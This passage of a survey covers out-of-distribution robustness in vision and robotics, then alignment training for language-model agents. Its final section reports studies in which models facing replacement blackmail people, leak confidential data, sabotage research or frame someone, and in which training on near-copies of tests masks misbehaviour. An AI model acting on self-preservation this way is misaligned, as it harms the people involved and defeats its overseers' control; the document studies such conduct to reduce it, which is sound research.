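*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes an outlier by mixing the features of two examples from different classes in proportions $a$ and $1-a$, so it needs neither collected outliers nor a generator. The method relies on *neural collapse*, a pattern that often appears late in training. In this pattern, the features of each class gather tightly around the class mean, and the class means lie at the same distance, $m$, from the overall centre, with equal angles between them.

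If there are $C$ classes, the angle $\theta$ between any two class means satisfies $\cos\theta=-1/(C-1)$. A mixture of two class means therefore lies at a distance $r$ from the centre, where

$$r^2=m^2\big[1-2a(1-a)(1-\cos\theta)\big]$$

With ten classes, $r$ is two-thirds of $m$ for an equal mixture and 89% of $m$ for a 90:10 mixture. Mixtures always lie closer to the centre than the class means, so distance from the centre can indicate how familiar an input is. BootOOD trains an extra output to place mixtures at several smaller distances, while the classifier trains as usual. The extra output is not needed after training.

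On CIFAR-10, BootOOD accepted 31.3% of near outliers, compared with 53.5% for a plain classifier with the softmax score and 19.7% for outlier exposure. On ImageNet-200, it accepted 53.2%, only a little less than the 54.8% for plain softmax. For far outliers, the results depended on the measure. On CIFAR-10, AUROC improved from 91.0% to 96.3%, but the share accepted rose slightly, from 31.4% to 33.1%. On ImageNet-200, both AUROC and the share accepted fell, from 90.1% to 89.3% and from 35.4% to 33.1% respectively.

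Wang, Qin and colleagues report that BootOOD also beat outlier exposure on near outliers for CIFAR-100, where it accepted 51.0% of them. This result is hard to reconcile with the 30.7% that Wan and colleagues measured for outlier exposure on the same benchmark.

The geometric explanation also fails on CIFAR-100. If outliers ended up closer to the centre, a score based on the size of the feature vector should detect them. This score gave the best result on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it accepted 98.8% of near outliers and had an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than guessing. The 51.0% comes from a different score, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities.

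### Whether a generator can go beyond its data

A generator that makes outliers from ordinary data can only rearrange the content of that data, which is a common argument against the approach. If the road classifier's training data contain no antlers, no mixture of buses and bicycles will show the network what antlers look like. VOS and BootOOD combine ordinary data with random numbers, and neither contains any information about deer.

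The missing information matters most when the network's features don't separate new objects from known ones. Li and colleagues' classifier for aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. Placing virtual outliers around the cats in that feature space can't exclude the dogs, which are already inside the boundary. Training would have to change the features, and virtual outliers contain no information about which differences between cats and dogs the new features should capture.

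However, the network can flag a deer without learning anything about deer, if the region of inputs it accepts is small enough to exclude them. Without training outliers, that region can be very large. Suppose a classifier separates cars centred on (0, 0) from lorries centred on (6, 0) using only the first feature. It is then as confident that an input at (0, 50) is a car as it is for one at (0, 0), although no car in the training data was near (0, 50). Training on a ring of outliers 3 to 4 units from the cars can lead the network to use the second feature too. If the outlier score keeps rising beyond the ring, the detector will also flag the input at (0, 50), despite never having trained on anything like it.

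The training loss doesn't guarantee that the score will keep rising beyond the ring, because there are no training examples there. VOS is also limited by its energy formula. If the last layer is linear, the energy halfway between two points can't be lower than at both of them, so a detector that rejects high energies can't reject points on opposite sides of the ring while accepting the class mean between them. For the detector to accept the cars and reject the ring, training has to change the earlier layers so that the features of cars move away from the outliers.

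Experiments show that tightening the accepted region can work. Botschen and colleagues raised the average AUROC over the eight test collections by training on images from a GAN that had seen only known classes, though the two collections of pure noise may account for part of the gain. VOS, which used no collected outliers, made a detector trained on driving scenes accept fewer unknown objects from other collections.

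Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues also tried mixing known images only with one another. This improved detection of near outliers less than MixOE did, and it rarely improved detection of far ones. They attribute the weaker results more to the training targets than to the lack of new content. A mixture of two known classes always has a target of at least 50% for one of them, so the network never learns to give very low confidence.

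A generator trained on web pictures can supply some of the missing content. For example, it could draw a deer for the road classifier, but it couldn't reliably draw the symptoms of a disease that nobody has yet photographed.

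## Training on distorted inputs to keep the right answer

Outlier exposure and its variants train a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Under a covariate shift such as fog, however, engineers usually want the classifier to give the right answer. The standard way to train for this is *data augmentation*, which distorts training examples and keeps their labels. In each training step, the program applies a random type and strength of distortion to a labeled photograph, then computes the usual classification loss with the original label.

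If $T$ is the chosen collection of distortions and $t$ is one of them, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[-\log f_y(t(x))\big]$$

Augmentation differs from outlier exposure mainly in its training target. For an image of a bus in fog, outlier exposure would train the model to assign 20% probability to each of the five classes, while augmentation trains it to assign 100% to "bus".

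Augmentation assumes that the distortion leaves the right answer unchanged. Changing the colours in pictures of traffic lights, for example, breaks this assumption. The loss also includes only the distortions in $T$, so only an experiment can show how well a network handles other distortions.

### Networks and people on the same distortions

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran that experiment with people for comparison. They grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern that limits further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Three to six people took part in each of twelve experiments, for a total of 82,880 trials.

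The networks all had essentially the same design, a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs. Each of the first nine was trained from scratch on a single kind of image, with the strength of any distortion varying at random. High-pass filtering keeps only fine detail such as edges. Phase noise scrambles the positions of the image's light and dark patterns. Uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The table gives accuracy at an intermediate distortion strength.

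| Test images | People | Network trained on clean colour photographs | Network trained on this kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean colour | 88.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Greyscale | 86.6% | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| Low contrast | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| High-pass filtering | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| Blur | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% |
| Phase noise | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |
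| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not measured | 6.1% | 79.4% |

The specialised networks did better than people on every distortion that people were also tested on. The comparison was not quite even, because people saw each picture only briefly and had about ten minutes of practice, while each network made 100 passes through its training data. But the results show that an ordinary network can learn to handle severe distortions.

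What the networks learned from one type of noise hardly carried over to the other, although the two look much alike to people. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on uniform noise, and the network trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, the same as guessing.

Averaging neighbouring pixels is a crude method that works on both kinds of noise, so the noises themselves don't force this failure. At the strengths in the table, uniform noise shifts a mid-grey pixel, with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.35 either way, a standard deviation of 0.20. Salt-and-pepper noise replaces the pixel with black or white one time in five, a standard deviation of 0.22. Replacing each pixel with the average of the 5-by-5 block around it divides both standard deviations by five, to about 0.04, though it blurs the image somewhat. The networks presumably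 learned something that depended on the details of one kind of noise.

The network trained on uniform noise also scored only 8.1% on clean colour photographs. All its training images were grey, with contrast cut to 30%, so ordinary photographs were out-of-distribution for it. Engineers normally avoid this problem by including undistorted photographs in the training mixture.

For other pairs of distortions, training on one sometimes raised accuracy on the other and sometimes lowered it. Training on high-pass images raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 13.1% to 39.8%, and on images with phase noise from 23.3% to 46.6%. Training on rotated images lowered accuracy on high-pass images from 21.1% to 8.3%.

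Geirhos and colleagues then trained nine more networks on uniform noise, eight of them with a second kind of image making up half the data. Some of these networks did much better on distortions missing from their training. For example, the one trained on uniform noise and high-pass images reached 79.1% on low contrast. However, these networks also trained for twice as long, which by itself raised accuracy on uniform noise from 80.3% to 89.8%, so the mixing may explain little of the improvement. Networks that had not trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored at most 6.3% on it.

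The last two networks each trained on every kind of image in the table except one. Both scored above 70% on all eight kinds they had trained on. The network trained without uniform noise scored 11.0% on it, and the network trained without salt-and-pepper noise scored 13.6% on that. Adding six more kinds of training image to salt-and-pepper noise and clean photographs therefore barely improved the score on uniform noise.

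This is a held-out test, and the result is about as bad as it could be. But it left out only two distortions, the two on which the plain network had done worst. A network trained on everything except blur might have done better on blur. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmentation with distortions alone may not be enough. They also pointed out that people coped with many of these distortions without having seen them before, so broad generalisation is possible in principle.

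### The dispute over natural shifts

By 2020, researchers had much more varied augmentations. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations to a photograph, such as shifting it or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results. DeepAugment randomly disturbs the weights and internal signals of an image-processing network, then passes photographs through it to produce strange but recognisable pictures. Both raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 software-made corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Two groups then asked whether such gains carry over to natural shifts, where nobody has altered the pictures to make them harder, and reached seemingly opposite answers.

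Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers. They began with a flaw in how people usually measured robustness. Networks that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on shifted ones too, so a method can appear to improve robustness when it has only improved accuracy in general. To remove this effect, they plotted the two accuracies for 78 standard networks and fitted a trend, $\beta$, which predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on ordinary ones. A network's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

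$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose a network has 76% accuracy on ordinary images, and the trend predicts 64% on shifted ones. If the network scores 66% on the shifted images, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Among nonstandard networks, the correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. The benefit of training on a distortion could be narrow. Changing the colour intensity of photographs lowered a standard network's accuracy by 12 points, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained on such changes by only 1 point. When both had to classify every frame in short video clips, the standard network lost 19 points and the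 trained one lost 18.

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to artificial shifts often transfers little or not at all to natural ones. Training on much larger and more diverse datasets was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys, cartoons and tattoos, and called the set ImageNet-R. They also collected Google Street View images of shopfronts, where the task is to name the type of business. The training images came from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and one of the tests used shops in France. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

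| Training | ImageNet photographs | Renditions | North American shops | French shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Repainting in artistic styles | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | not tested | not tested |

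DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on renditions by more than 10 points while leaving the error on photographs almost unchanged, so general accuracy can't explain the gain. The combination also did best on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, although neither method uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the blurry photographs, which suggests that artificial blur is a fair substitute for real blur.

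On French shops, however, the error rate roughly doubled whichever augmentation the network had trained with, and three of the four augmentations made it slightly worse. French shops differ from North American ones in architecture and design, and adding noise or changing colours does not reproduce those differences. Pictures from other years or from an older camera caused almost no extra errors, so augmentation had little to improve. In a fourth collection, photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint and how much of the garment was hidden, augmentation helped little beyond what better ordinary accuracy would explain.

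The two groups differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their comparison. The best network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 11.2 points above the trend on ImageNet-R. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a collection of images of objects in varied scenes.

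Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues showed that artificial distortions *can* help with natural shifts, which is compatible with Taori and colleagues' finding that they don't do so *consistently*. Paintings and blurry photographs differ from ordinary photographs mainly in texture and fine detail, which most augmentations also change. Photographs of French shopfronts and newly collected photographs differ mainly in what they show.

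### Similarity between the training distortion and the test

This explanation implies that augmentation should help more when the training distortions look more like the test distortions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this for artificial corruptions. They first observed that networks trained on shifted and rotated pictures did well on motion blur without training on blur, whereas networks trained on colour changes gained nothing. This happened because the training program overlaid several transformed copies of each picture, and overlaid copies of a shifted picture look like motion blur.

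To measure such resemblance, they described each distortion $t$ by its average effect on the features of a network without special augmentation:

$$h(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(t(x))-\phi(x)\big]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the network's last hidden layer for the picture $x$. The distance from an augmentation method to a test corruption is the distance from the corruption's average $h$ to the nearest of 100,000 distortions sampled from the method. They used the nearest distortion rather than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels), error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

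They then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple operations and tested each classifier on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so classifiers trained with operations closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it. Brightness was among the exceptions, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary pictures.

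If similarity matters this much, methods that do well on ImageNet-C may do so partly because the distortions they train on resemble its corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, with strengths chosen so that a plain network's error rate was about the same on both sets. The table gives error rates. AutoAugment uses combinations of operations that a search found to improve ordinary accuracy, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

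| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian improve results on ImageNet-C by almost the same amount, 8.9 and 8.8 points. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix keeps 5.3 points of its improvement, while Patch Gaussian keeps only 1.1. This makes sense because Patch Gaussian trains on one kind of noise, which resembles several ImageNet-C corruptions, while AugMix trains on a wide range of distortions. DeepAugment combined with AugMix keeps a little over half of its improvement. The dissimilar corruptions don't seem to be harder in general, since five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other things, such as more data or a different design, showed no consistent drop.

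Averages over the ten corruptions still hide large differences between them. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on one wave-like noise pattern from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on a corruption called inverse sparkles it cut the error only from 76.7% to 74.3%. A benchmark with a slightly different choice of corruptions could have shown a noticeably different average improvement.

The measure has weaknesses. One of the supposedly dissimilar corruptions, which scatters dark pixels over the picture, is much like impulse noise in concept, and every augmentation method reduced the error on it considerably. Engineers also can't calculate the distance to a corruption that nobody has thought of. Training on many different distortions is therefore sensible, because one of them is more likely to be close to whatever corruption turns up. The extra distortions do little harm, because Mintun and colleagues found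 that adding many dissimilar distortions raised error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it.

They also suggested treating distortions like any other data, with separate sets for training, tuning and testing. If each distortion counts as one data point, the datasets are tiny. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions, and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations.

### Results from 2025

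Scores on the established benchmarks have continued to rise. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on computer-generated images, some repainted in other styles, combined with simple random distortions. They reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. AugMix reached about 89% in the 2021 experiments, with a different network. Accuracy was lower on tasks with more classes, at 74.9% on the 100-class version and 50.9% on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet version. The method worked well with some existing augmentations but not with others, so engineers can't simply combine them all. These scores are for familiar corruptions and don't show how much of the gain would carry over to dissimilar ones.

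Repainting made the generated pictures less realistic by a standard measure, but they were still useful for training. To study realism directly, Liu, Bader and Kim (2025), in *Does Feasibility Matter?*, edited one attribute in photographs of pets, aircraft and cars. Some edits were plausible, such as a Yorkshire terrier on a lake shore, and others were implausible, such as the same dog on an oil rig. They then fine-tuned the pre-trained model CLIP on the edited images. Plausible and implausible edits mostly led to accuracies within 0.3 points of each other.

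Accuracy depended more on which attribute they edited. Training only on pictures with edited backgrounds gave an average accuracy of 92.0% when the backgrounds were plausible and 91.4% when they were implausible, compared with 90.8% for training on the original photographs. Editing the colour or texture of the object itself often lowered accuracy, perhaps because colour and texture help to distinguish breeds of dog or models of aircraft, so changing them can remove evidence for the label. These accuracies were measured on the original test photographs of pets, aircraft and cars, so they don't show whether training on strange backgrounds prepares a network for other strange conditions.

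Two 2025 studies of road scenes add evidence to the 2020 dispute. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, on both artificial corruptions and ACDC, a collection of real scenes in bad weather and poor light. The networks' average results across the artificial corruptions correlated strongly with their results on ACDC. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports a similar comparison for each corruption separately. Results on ACDC correlated strongly with results on artificial snow, but only weakly with results on artificial fog and brightness changes.

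This result is useful for testing, because running software on existing photographs is much cheaper than sending a car out in a snowstorm, but it is weaker evidence about training. Some of the correlation may arise because better networks do better on everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues had removed by subtracting the trend. Even if tests on artificial snow rank networks correctly, a network trained on it could learn to handle only the software's snowflakes, as happened with the two noises in 2018. The correlation for fog is weak, so an engineer who wants the road classifier to work in fog has reason to test it on real foggy photographs too.

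### Perturbations chosen to cause errors

Unlike fog or noise, an attacker can target a particular classifier by looking for the small change to a picture that is most likely to make it fail. The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which finds such changes during training and adds the altered pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. It is a form of augmentation in which the distortions keep adapting to the classifier.

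Defenders have to decide which changes count as small, and might limit either the largest change to any single pixel or the combined size of all the changes. Robustness under one limit often fails to carry over to another. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes whose combined size was limited. It classified 63.5% of digits correctly under such changes, but only 2.2% when the limit applied to each pixel instead.

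An obvious remedy is to train on several types of perturbation and minimise the average loss. But an average can look good while one type still defeats the network, and an attacker will pick that type. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore treated each type as a separate kind of shift and added a penalty for unequal performance:

$$L=\text{average loss over types}+\beta\times\text{variance of the loss across types}$$

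Suppose the losses on three types are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8. The average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.51, so with $\beta=1$ the total is 1.31. A network with a loss of 0.9 on every type has a slightly worse average, but its variance is zero, so its total is 0.9 and minimizing the total favors it. The hope is that a network with no especially weak type among those it trained on will also have fewer weak spots among types it didn't train on.

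The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the rows that combine several types, a picture counts as correct only if the network gets it right under all of them, since an attacker can try each in turn.

| Test | Training on one type | Average over types | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 80.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| All size-limited perturbations | 16.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% |
| Size-limited perturbations new to all three networks | 28.9% | 16.9% | 27.9% |
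| Recolouring (new to all three) | 50.5% | 24.5% | 63.5% |
| Slight warping (new to all three) | 12.1% | 4.0% | 31.8% |

The penalty beat simple averaging on every perturbation test, including recolouring and warping, which differ in kind from anything in its training. So training for equal performance seems to produce some robustness to perturbation types not used in training. The results are more mixed in comparison with training on a single well-chosen type. Simple averaging did worse than this on every test, and the penalised network was a point behind it on new size-limited perturbations.

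On handwritten digits, the penalty raised accuracy against the combined perturbations from 3.4% to 25.9%, but at least one perturbation still defeated the penalised network on about three pictures in four. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.0% to 90.0%, a large loss for a system that attackers rarely target. Ibrahim and colleagues make no guarantee about attacks they didn't test.

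## Very broad training data in vision, robotics and language models

Augmentation and outlier exposure both rely on variety that engineers choose in advance. A more ambitious approach is to train on so much data, from so many sources, that few later inputs are unfamiliar. Models trained this way work well in many conditions where earlier ones failed, so it is reasonable to hope that unfamiliar inputs will gradually stop being a serious problem.

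This success may come from learning something that carries over to new conditions, or from training data that already contained those conditions. Someone who just wants a classifier that works on drawings can mostly ignore the difference, but it matters a great deal for things that no dataset contains, such as a disease that has not yet appeared.

### Near-human accuracy on distorted pictures

In 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people did much better than an ordinary network on most kinds of distorted picture. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a 2021 follow-up that compared people with 52 networks on 17 collections of unusual pictures, using more than 85,000 human trials. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy, and two of them beat it on average. Network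 design made little systematic difference. Popular designs trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images still did clearly worse than people.

None of the 52 networks came close to people on low-pass filtering, a form of blur that removes fine detail. The networks also made different mistakes from people. The follow-up measured this with *error consistency*:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

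Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each observer is right 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Even the best networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with each other. Networks therefore seem to use different clues from people, and could fail in conditions that people find easy, even when they match people's average accuracy.

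### Removing drawings from the training data

A collection of 14 million pictures probably contains many that are blurred, grey or hand-drawn, so these results don't show whether the networks generalised. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) investigated this for drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects. It used CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures, which recognises renditions far better than networks trained on ImageNet.

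An earlier study had removed every training picture that closely resembled a test picture, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions of some kind. A drawing of a teapot can teach a network about drawings even if the test contains only drawings of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the whole style:

1. They labeled 19,000 random pictures from a web collection of 200 million as photographs, renditions or ambiguous.
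2. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the whole collection, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the pictures selected for each group belonged there.
3. This produced 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They left out everything else.
4. They trained CLIP from scratch on the photographs alone, on a random selection of the same size, and on mixtures in which renditions replaced some of the photographs.

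The table gives average accuracy on five test collections of photographs and seven of renditions, after a similar clean-up of the test pictures.

| Training set (57 million pictures) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

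CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on them but did slightly better on photographs. The strict sorting also removed borderline pictures such as collages, which could explain some of the loss. But putting back only clear renditions restored the accuracy, so their absence was probably the main cause. On most rendition tests, networks trained only on photographs had about 40% of the accuracy of networks trained on random web pictures, whether the training set contained 4 million pictures or 57 million.

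An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing, so some of what the network learned from photographs carries over to renditions. The true figure may be a little lower, because an error rate of 2% in the sorting would leave about a million wrongly sorted pictures among the photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Broad data can therefore be useful even for a shift it doesn't cover, if engineers can later find some examples of that shift.

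On new collections of photographs, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, however, the photograph-only network kept all of CLIP's effective robustness, its margin over the accuracy trend. This could be real generalisation, but the 57 million web photographs it was trained on presumably include many odd angles and cluttered rooms, so the test photographs may resemble its training data.

### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

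Another way to separate generalisation from familiarity is to invent new shifts. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the blur, noise and compression in ImageNet-C are common on the web, so these distortions no longer count as out-of-distribution for models trained on web pictures. The researchers designed six distortions that should be very rare on the web and applied each at five strengths to pictures from 16 everyday categories.

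They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. EVA-G, a large model trained on tens of millions of images, had the highest average accuracy. To find out how much usable information the distortions leave in the pictures, they also further trained another large model, ViT-H, on 336,000 pictures with exactly these distortions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths, with the best person's score for each distortion.

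| Distortion | Best person | EVA-G | ViT-H | ViT-H after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic made of other pictures | 58.0% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Displaced strips and colours | 78.7% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Short vertical lines | 55.3% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Small patches from other pictures | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
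| Light and dark checkerboard | 63.4% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Average | 55.2% | 67.5% | 57.3% | 87.7% |

A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, and the best large models scored more than three times as high on distortions they had probably never encountered, which is good evidence of generalisation. But ViT-H gained another 30 points from training on the distortions themselves, so the pictures contained enough information for those extra correct answers, and broad training alone had not taught the model how to use it.

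The large models' advantage over people may not extend to other distortions. Some of these models, including EVA, learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, which Li, Klein and colleagues suggest could explain their success when patches or shapes cover the object. But the benefit can be narrow. The larger of two versions of BEiT-v2, which also learned from hidden patches, scored 43.8% with small patches but only 11.8% with geometric shapes, where guessing would score about 6%.

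The models may also rely on the background. At the highest strength, patches covered about 92% of the object, but some models could still name the object, probably from the visible scenery. A model that recognises boats by the water around them could do well on this test but fail on a boat towed along a road.

Results on familiar distortions are a reasonable but imprecise guide to results on these new ones. Among 40 models that did well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C results was 0.66. If there are no ties, about 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks. Li, Klein and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, since its distortions will no longer be new to models that have learned from them.

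### Randomised simulators in robotics

Robot developers can produce varied training data with a simulator, but no simulator matches the real world exactly. A controller trained with a single value for friction may learn movements that work only at that value. *Domain randomisation* avoids this by varying the simulator's settings. At the start of each practice run, the program draws random values for quantities such as friction, weight, motor delay and lighting. If $\xi$ is the list of settings, $P$ is the distribution they come from, and $R(\pi,\xi)$ is the reward that controller $\pi$ earns under those settings, training tries to maximise

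$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[R(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

This is the same idea as augmentation, but it varies simulator settings instead of distorting pictures. The hope is that the controller's real-world inputs will resemble another draw from $P$.

The ranges are hard to choose. If training varies friction between half and one and a half times its estimated value, and the real value is double the estimate, the real robot is outside the range. But if the range is very wide from the start, the task may be too hard to learn. OpenAI dealt with this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) by widening the ranges gradually:

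1. Training begins with a single value for each setting.
2. From time to time, the program fixes one setting at the edge of its current range and measures how well the controller does.
3. If the controller does well enough, the program widens the range at that edge. If it does badly, the program narrows it.

The controller trained only in simulation, then solved a real cube in 60% of attempts, and in 20% with the hardest scrambles. It could also keep turning the cube when experimenters put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe. The simulator had included none of these disturbances. OpenAI didn't measure success rates under them, so how much they hurt performance is unclear.

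The glove may not have been very new to the controller, since a glove mainly changes friction, which training had varied. Tied fingers are a more convincing example of a new disturbance. The controller also had a memory, so it could adjust its movements to how the cube responded without having practised with that exact disturbance. But randomisation can vary only what the simulator represents, so it can't produce a loose screw if the simulator has no setting for one, however wide the other ranges are.

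### Which dimensions to broaden in alignment training

Alignment training is meant to make a language model behave as its developers intend. For years it consisted mostly of conversations, but many models now also work as *agents*, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. For an agent, the input is the situation it faces and the correct output is acceptable behaviour, so behaving well in an unfamiliar situation is a form of OOD generalisation.

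The robustness gained from broad training data can fail when a language model goes from conversing to taking actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

One proposal is to broaden alignment training by adding more kinds of decisions, such as whether to evade human control or what to do with an opportunity to gain power. Developers would also vary the circumstances of each decision, including its length, subject and available tools. A program could generate these scenarios, and they might only need to make up a small share of the total training.

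The main difficulty is that nobody knows which dimensions of the training data to broaden. A simulator has a list of settings to vary, but there is no such list for situations that call for honesty. Several rules can also fit the same examples. "Be honest" and "be honest when somebody can check" lead to the same behaviour in every scenario where a grader checks the answer, so adding more of these scenarios can't teach a model which rule its developers meant.

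Some of the dimensions that matter are ones few people would think to vary, such as the model's name. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave it a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude".

They also added descriptions of software tools to training conversations where the tools were not useful, and made the accompanying instructions more varied. These changes made the model learn to behave well in agent tests faster, by a small but significant amount. Experiments like these can find useful dimensions to vary only among those that researchers think to try.

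### Teaching principles instead of cases

Training on principles may avoid the need to list every dimension. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on documents explaining certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same examples of the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political positions. The examples were compatible with both values, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

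They then tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can take harmful actions to prevent this, such as leaking confidential data. The training examples were single-turn conversations without tools. The table gives the rate of harmful behaviour for two openly available models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
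|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

This is substantial transfer from conversations to agent tasks. But the principles dealt specifically with self-preservation and protecting one's goals, so only the format of the test was new. The advantage of the documents also depended on how many examples followed. With enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

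Kutasov and colleagues studied similar tests, in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 artificial scenarios that closely resembled the tests and showed the model behaving well. This reduced harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses lowered it to about 1%.

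However, training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

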